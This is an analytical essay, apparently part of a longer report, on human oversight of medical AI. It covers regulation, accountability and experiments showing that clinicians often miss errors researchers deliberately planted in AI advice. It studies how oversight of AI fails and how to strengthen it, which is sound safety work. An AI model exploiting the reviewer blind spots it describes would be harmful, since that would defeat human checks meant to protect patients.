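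Agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right, for the same reason that agreement between readers is. In *MedRealMM*, three models gave similar scores and agreed with a physician panel about as well as with each other. But in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics made models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human graders.

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still miss a dangerous answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to medical questions and used a language model to plant one error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians reviewed a sample and said in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

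The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answers won 60% of the time on HealthBench. A rate of 50% would mean that the rubric scores didn't distinguish the two versions. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the rate was close to 50%.

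The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact that the error had changed. Physicians who write a rubric in advance can require an answer to mention the right drug, but they can't list every wrong dose or invented study that a model might add. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against web search results, using altered answers that the rubric had scored the same as the originals. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of the claims flagged in them may have been wrong.

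## Experts as the people who answer for the result

Even an AI system that beat every doctor on every test would sometimes harm a patient, and that patient would want someone to explain what happened and put it right. Some physicians argue that medicine needs human oversight for this reason, whether or not the overseer makes the system more accurate. But as the earlier break-even calculation showed, a doctor who can overrule very accurate software may add more errors than they fix. Anyone who wants the doctor there to take responsibility has to explain why that is worth any extra errors, or find a way for the doctor to answer for the result without making it worse.

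### Decisions with no single correct answer

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made the case for accountability in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, but are more concerned with what happens after the diagnosis. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that clinical trials did not cover. Parsons and Rodman think that good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer, and that someone must be accountable when they do.

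Suppose a blood thinner cuts a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raises the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3% (the figures are invented). Among 100 such patients, the drug prevents 3 strokes and causes 2 bleeds. A patient who considers a stroke twice as bad as a bleed should take it (3 × 2 − 2 = 4), but one who considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke should not (3 − 2 × 2 = −1). More accurate predictions of the two risks would not make these patients agree, because they disagree about how bad each outcome is.

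But software could ask each patient which outcome they fear more and do the same calculation. The example shows that the decision has to take the patient's values into account, but a doctor isn't necessarily needed for that. Parsons and Rodman want a doctor because they believe someone who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

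They add the condition that the doctor must still reason about the decision and have a stake in the outcome. By that standard, the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches did not take responsibility for them.

The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) takes a similar position. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, guiding the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. It includes accountability under clinical judgement, as something technology alone can't provide. The AMA expects technology to take over some of the tasks physicians perform today, and does not want to keep them all.

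The framework doesn't explain why a hospital or a software company couldn't be accountable instead. The AMA produced it with the Digital Medicine Society. One aim on the society's agenda for a preparatory meeting in May was already to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" (Digital Medicine Society, 2026), so the participants began by assuming that such responsibilities exist. The AMA also represents physicians, who would lose work if these responsibilities didn't exist.

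### How the fear of blame changes a decision

Having something to lose changes how doctors decide, though the change may not help the patient. *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), gives an example. A specialist judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrules the tool and the tool is right, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the specialist may be liable.

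Suppose that for the patient, a delayed cancer diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If *p* is the probability of cancer, a biopsy is the better choice when:

20p > 1 − p

This is true when p is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Suppose that for the specialist, being blamed for missing a cancer that the software had flagged is 200 times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy that the software had recommended. Ordering the biopsy is then better for the specialist whenever p is above 1/201, or 0.5%. If the probability of cancer is 2%, the specialist is safer ordering a biopsy that the patient is better off without.

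Accountability helps patients most when the doctor's stake resembles theirs. A doctor who will see the patient again has to deal with the complications of a needless procedure as well as the results of a missed diagnosis. A doctor who mainly fears a lawsuit has less reason to avoid the needless procedure, since patients are probably much more likely to sue over a missed diagnosis.

### What the EU AI Act requires

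In the current text of the European Union's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 2 doesn't mention having someone to answer for the result, so the Act, unlike Parsons and Rodman, justifies oversight mainly by the harm it prevents.

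Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build safeguards into it, specify measures for the organisation that will use it (the deployer), or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table applies them to hypothetical software that flags bleeds on head scans.

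| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that developers tested it only on adults, and notice if its alerts suddenly double |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a scan without an alert may still show a bleed |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a "70% probability" means for this hospital's patients |
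| 4(d) | Choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report a bleed that the software missed |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch it off and return to ordinary reading |

Paragraph 5 is much stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

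Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires people to approve individual results. The rest of the article requires that they be able to step in, which someone on the loop could do. Toro-Tobon writes that the EU, the FDA and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But Article 14 doesn't go that far, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use without such a review.

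Clause 4(b) is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it will be hard to enforce and that it places too much of the duty on providers, although design and working conditions also cause automation bias. A provider might satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning even if the hospital gives its radiologists 30 seconds per scan. However, Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

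None of these oversight duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The later date covers most medical AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is true of the vast majority.

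The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate those in medical-device law, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* (caleaeuropeana.ro). The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

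### What American regulators ask of physicians

In the United States, state medical boards license physicians and can discipline them. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. The policy isn't binding, as JD Supra notes, but it shows how state boards may judge physicians' use of AI.

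A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient comes to harm. Nor can the physician ignore the output. The FSMB recognises that some software is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached its answer, but still expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation and to explain why following or rejecting the answer met the standard of care.

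This requires far more of the individual doctor than Article 14 does. If software makes 60 recommendations a day and a doctor spends two minutes considering and documenting each one, that takes two hours. Two minutes may also be too little. Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that a physician may have to read the underlying studies and reconstruct the whole argument to check a recommendation properly, which leaves little reason to use AI. He thinks the FSMB's expectation made sense in 2024 but doubts it now, because newer studies suggest that physicians often miss AI errors.

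The FSMB also wants the hospitals and insurers that choose the software to train physicians to use it, show them reports on how well it performs, and review it regularly. It wants developers to design the software so that medical boards can audit it. But the boards regulate physicians, so they can discipline a doctor who relied on bad software but not the company that sold it.

The FDA regulates software but not how doctors practise. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that gives clinicians recommendations can escape regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. The FDA's guidance on decision-support software interprets the conditions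 for developers. A product may qualify even if busy clinicians seldom review the basis for its recommendations.

This gives developers a reason to keep a doctor formally in charge, since a product that decides by itself would face closer regulation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list this regulatory arbitrage as one way law encourages companies to put a human in the loop. A doctor's presence may therefore reflect how a company wanted its product classified more than what anyone judged patients to need.

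### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites her idea and warns organisations not to use human oversight to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

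A doctor who reviews AI output could easily be in this position. The hospital chooses the software and sets how many patients the doctor sees in an hour, and the developer decides what the software shows. The doctor controls none of these decisions, but they largely determine whether the doctor can catch an error. If the doctor misses one, an investigator will find a qualified person who could have overruled the software and did not. The hospital can then blame the doctor and keep both the software and the schedule.

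Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). By his count, which Crootof and colleagues cite, more than forty government policies require human oversight of algorithms. Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms because a human seems to be watching. He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the case.

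Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering phrase for what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm lacks some human ability, so they add a human and expect to get the strengths of both. But people behave differently when they work with a machine, and the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. The three law professors' shared criticism of the rules is more persuasive because they disagree about how useful AI is and take no common position on whether humans should stay in the loop.

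Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the human is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of those it affects, and being accountable. These roles need different working conditions. A doctor who is there to correct errors needs a good chance of spotting them, while one who is there to protect a patient's dignity mainly needs time to listen. If a rule requires only "a human", a hospital can fill the post without providing for any of these roles. They treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid.

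These are strong objections to making doctors answer for things they can't control. They are weaker against Parsons and Rodman, who also reject accountability in name only. A hospital could give its doctors more time, let them stop using a bad tool, and accept its share of the liability. Removing the doctor would end the unfairness to the doctor, but it would not by itself make the developer or the hospital answer to the patient.

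### If the software had the licence

In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that governments license autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel later disagreed publicly about how much doctors add to good AI, so one can support licensing without taking Emanuel's side. Regulators have considered similar ideas. In its policy, the FSMB advises boards to check how their states define the practice of medicine, so they can continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise". In an August discussion paper, the FDA considered assessing medical devices based on generative AI much as regulators assess physicians, according to Axios.

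A physician's licence shows that the holder has passed certain tests, limits what they may do, and gives a board something to revoke. The first two functions could carry over to software fairly easily. For example, a board could test a system on cases it has not seen and license it only to renew prescriptions for stable patients.

Taking a licence away from software would be harder than taking one away from a doctor. If a board suspends a doctor with 2,000 patients, other doctors can probably see them, but clinics may have no room for the 2 million patients of a suspended software system. The board might therefore hesitate even when it has good grounds. However, a suspension would stop a fault in the software everywhere at once, which no board can do with a mistake that thousands of doctors share.

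The threat of losing a licence can't deter software, so the penalty has to fall on a company, a hospital or a person. Suppose a system causes serious harm to 1 patient in 1,000 and the average compensation is $100,000, for an expected cost of $100 per patient. If the developer pays, halving the rate of harm saves it $50 per patient, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on safety. If the claims go to the doctors who use the software, the developer saves nothing directly. Making the developer liable partly answers Parsons and Rodman, because the company behind a system can have a great deal to lose even if the system does not. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability by contract.

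Company liability has weaknesses too. A small developer may go bankrupt before it pays, although a licence could require insurance. Patients who don't know that the software made a mistake won't file a claim. A company that pays for missed cancers but not for needless biopsies has the same incentive as the thyroid specialist, and it can set one overcautious threshold for every patient.

A company can pay compensation and correct its software, but the patient may also want to talk to someone who understands the case. Parsons and Rodman would probably not be satisfied with a clinician who only explained the software's decision, because that clinician would not have reasoned through the decision or have a stake in it. A licence could instead cover only the diagnosis, and the company would be liable for that. The patient would then make choices like the one about the blood thinner with a doctor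 who answers for the advice.

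## Can clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes?

It is fair to hold doctors responsible for an AI system's advice only if they have a reasonable chance of noticing when it is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. In three experiments published in 2026, doctors and medical students missed many of the AI's errors. None of the experiments involved real patients, and researchers disagree about how to interpret one of them.

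### Three experiments with faulty AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which *NEJM AI* published in April 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. The advice was sound on every case for half of them, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six cases for the other half. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the advice.

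The physicians with sound advice gave the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). These averages understate the effect of an error, because the others also had sound advice on half of their cases. If they also scored 90.5% on those cases, they scored about 62% on the cases with flawed advice. Some physicians may have got the latter right because they never opened the advice.

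Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The 15.8% isn't comparable with the 62%, because a physician can overlook a false sentence and still reach the right diagnosis. Experienced doctors might find more.

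The third experiment tested whether doctors notice when a working system begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

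Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

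The participants who trusted the AI too much when it failed had been too sceptical of it in the first block, when it worked. The AI alone would have scored 90% in that block, so they must have rejected almost one in ten of its correct answers, or more if they corrected any of its errors. That is nearly five times the 2% in the earlier break-even example.

This was a laboratory task without a patient to examine. Few real systems would fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, but a sudden drop should be easier to notice than a gradual decline. The students' inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result, since Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for work experience.

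### Automation, or just bad advice?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores in their trial to automation bias, meaning too much trust in the machine. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician might make the same mistake after reading a colleague's confident but wrong referral letter.

They are right about the design. Everyone in the trial could consult advice from ChatGPT, and the groups differed only in whether it contained errors. To isolate the effect of automation, the researchers would need two more groups that read exactly the same sound and flawed advice but believed an experienced colleague had written it. They could then calculate:

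effect of automation = (fall in accuracy with the AI label) − (fall in accuracy with the colleague label)

Suppose flawed advice lowers physicians' accuracy from 90% to 62% when they think it comes from AI. If accuracy falls just as far when they think the advice comes from a colleague, the effect of automation is zero and the critics are right. If it falls only to 80% with a colleague, automation accounts for 18 of the 28 percentage points lost.

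The published comparison combines the harm from flawed advice with the loss of helpful advice. Adding a group that received no advice would separate the two. If physicians in that group scored 70% on these cases, flawed advice would account for 8 points of the difference, and the lack of helpful advice would account for the other 20.

Such a trial would have to be large. The original result has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If a second pair of groups of the same size were added, the difference between the two falls would have a margin of about 12 points, which could easily hide a modest effect of automation.

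*Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment, used a similar design. Physicians read chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made their diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. Radiologists also rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when it carried the AI label. The label may matter in some settings, but these experiments mostly support the objection.

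How a hospital should respond depends on why its doctors accept an AI system's mistakes. Warnings about AI may help if doctors trust machines too much. But if they trust any plausible advice too much, a colleague's second opinion could mislead them in the same way, and they need a way to check the advice itself.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by having half of their participants classify each recording, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

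Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference is weak evidence, because each group had 24 people and the block had ten recordings. But the initial answers of those who formed a view first had not become measurably less accurate from block to block, so the AI was leading them to abandon correct answers.

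They may have had a good reason. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In a choice between two answers, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the AI is:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer to the AI. The table shows how quickly deferring becomes a bad policy as the AI gets worse.

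| AI's true accuracy | How often the doctor and the AI disagree | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

Participants could have noticed the failure by tracking how often they disagreed with the AI, but they seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement.

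Software can count disagreements more reliably than a busy doctor can, but only if doctors record their own answers first. Cognitive forcing might therefore help a hospital discover that a system is failing, even when it doesn't improve decisions about individual patients. But it takes longer, and it may make good advice less useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped physicians more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

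### Warning lights, explanations and training

Another remedy is to tell doctors which answers need the most scrutiny. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of them. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a confidence rating and a traffic light for each case.

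The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary doesn't report the flawed and sound cases separately. If the cues helped only with the flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points. But they might also have helped by reassuring physicians when the advice was sound. The study was posted as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review.

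The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them new evidence, much like a second opinion. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. To find out whether the evidence or the reminder helped, researchers could give another group a light that reminds them to check every case but doesn't indicate which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

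The light may also work better on errors the researchers planted than on those a language model makes itself. Other models had a good chance of detecting the inconsistency in the altered advice. When a language model makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same mistake and give the advice a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would then be less likely to look further.

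Explanations have mixed effects. In 2026, Spitzer and colleagues published an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, some with GPT-4's help and some without. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. For those who saw only an answer or a list of five possible diagnoses, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

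The list made radiologists more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for others. But the AI was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two unusual cases could have changed these percentages considerably.

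Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Their figures support this when the step-by-step explanation is compared with the list, but not with the bare answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare answer. The explanation's advantage over the bare answer seems to have other sources, including GPT-4's higher accuracy when it had to explain its steps (80% against 75%).

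An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Beginners may be especially vulnerable because they know too little to spot the faulty reasoning.

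Many hospitals will prefer training, since it doesn't require them to change the software. Everyone in the *NEJM AI* trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial shows only that this amount did not prevent automation bias. Ashoo concludes from it that training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. The traffic-light trial also recruited only trained physicians. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to receive it and others to wait, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

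### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be less able to do so after years of relying on AI. The best-known clinical evidence of such deskilling comes from four centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares camera examinations of the bowel done without AI before and after the centres began using AI to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

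A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that did not adopt AI would help. If detection there had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, something other than AI would probably have caused about half of the drop in Poland.

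Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to a machine marking polyps on the screen and look less carefully when it is off. That would still harm patients, but it might wear off after a few weeks without AI. A single before-and-after comparison doesn't distinguish lost skill from less careful looking.

AI can reduce doctors' skill and still help patients while it is running. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials which concluded that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than ordinary ones. Suppose AI finds 80 of every 100 polyps, a doctor alone finds 75, and each misses polyps independently of the other. Together they miss 5 (20 × 0.25). If the doctor's detection rate drops to 60%, together they miss 8, which is still fewer than the 25 the doctor originally missed alone, but the doctor now misses 40 when the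 software is down.

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. In this example, that would keep the doctor's skills up, but in patients examined on practice days the doctor would miss 25 polyps in every 100 instead of 5. Practising on stored videos would avoid these extra misses but might not preserve the skill of handling a camera inside a patient. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may also help doctors keep their skills, but they did not test this.

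### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Ashoo notes that a doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists and contains the claim, but that it is much harder to judge whether the AI's conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the particular patient. An answer with accurate citations can therefore still be dangerous.

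Time helps doctors catch an AI system's mistakes only if they have a way to use it. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had more than 12 minutes for each case and could use ordinary medical references, but the AI's errors still lowered their scores. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. These are sensible minimum conditions, but a doctor could have all four and still be unable to tell that a plausible answer is wrong.

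Independent evidence can settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay the recording as often as they liked, but they could not examine the patient or order another test. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI known to be right 96% of the time, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the AI. If an ultrasound scan that is right 98% of the time and makes unrelated errors then agrees with the doctor, the odds become about 8 to 1 in the doctor's favour, because the scan is 49 times as likely to show that result if the doctor is right. Rereading the AI's explanation could not have changed the odds in this way, because the explanation depends on the same recording.

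Reviewers also need feedback in a form that lets them see the error. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI labelled patients with an invented disease as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, since the treatment worked equally well in both groups. Doctors who saw the patients' results still judged it more effective in the group labelled highly sensitive, even in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect.

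That could happen in a clinic. Suppose 70% of patients recover with or without treatment, and a doctor treats 80 of 100 patients the AI labels "highly sensitive" but only 40 of 100 others. The doctor will see 56 treated patients recover in the first group and 28 in the second. The treatment will seem to work twice as often for the labeled patients unless someone also counts the untreated patients who recovered. A hospital could do that counting and show doctors the recovery rates for treated and untreated patients side by side.

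Hospitals can also measure how often their reviewers catch errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the system's outputs and counting how many of them the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 46% and 74%. A hospital could run the test on past cases, so that no patient is at risk, and tell each reviewer afterwards what they missed. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the system makes.

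## How clinical AI pipelines divide the work between experts and algorithms

Clinicians often miss an AI system's mistakes when they check its answers one at a time, but they can control it in other ways. They can decide what the system looks for before it is used on patients, set limits on what it may do, or read only the cases where a person is most likely to help. There are now working examples in retinal screening, insulin dosing, prescription renewal and breast screening.

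### A retinal screener from design to referral

IDx-DR relies on experts before and after the screening decision, but not for the decision itself. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells the system as LumineticsCore.

| Stage | What experts supply | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The severity scale and the threshold for referral | Nothing |
| Building the software | Knowledge of which lesions matter | Learns to find the lesions and combine the findings |
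| Testing | The reference standard and the minimum scores | Gives a result for each patient |
| Taking photographs | A protocol and training for clinic staff | Checks each image and asks for new ones |
| Screening | Nothing | Chooses between referral and another screening in 12 months |
| Referral | Examination, diagnosis and treatment | Nothing |

The software refers patients at level 35 or higher on the severity scale. Professional guidance recommends only closer follow-up at level 35 but immediate evaluation at level 53. The software gives patients at both levels the same result, so the eye-care provider has to work out which referrals are urgent. In the main trial behind the FDA's decision, the software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that needed immediate evaluation. It missed 25 patients in total, and the other 24 had milder disease.

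Because the maker paid for the trial, Abràmoff and colleagues arranged for an outside firm to lock the software before the first patient enrolled. The firm also stored the results and did all the maintenance, so the maker could not adjust the software as results came in.

Ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. If the software rejected their images three times, they used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils and tried again. Of these patients, 819 had both a result from the software and a complete grading from the Wisconsin reading center, which set the reference standard.

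| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The official results are a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The table gives slightly different figures (87.4% and 89.5%) because the official ones come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the researchers recruited to find enough cases.

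The table leaves out 73 people. For 40 of them, the reading center had no complete grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target, and its specificity 89.8%. For the other 33, the software produced no result because the photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, screening finds 183 of 208 diseased patients (88%), though specificity falls to 86%. If the clinic sends them home, screening finds only 173 of the 208 (83%). Someone has to make this choice, and it affects how well screening works even though the software stays the same.

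An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same images that the software analyzed. In the trial, the reading center had wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by professionals, so it could find disease that the software's images did not show. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13.

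In ordinary use, the software sends its result directly to the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

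Such access can matter more than a few points of sensitivity. Suppose a specialist would catch 95 of every 100 diseased patients, but only 45% of patients go for the examination. The specialist then finds about 43. If software at the primary-care clinic flags 87 of the 100 and 60% of those keep their referral appointment, about 52 reach a specialist. But if only 40% keep the appointment, about 35 do, and the clinic would have done better to persuade more people to go directly to the specialist.

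### Insulin doses inside a clinician's limits

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. It is an example of bounded autonomy, in which a system acts within limits set by experts, without case-by-case review. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood-sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how non-emergency episodes of low or high blood sugar should be handled. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates each dose from the clinician's plan.

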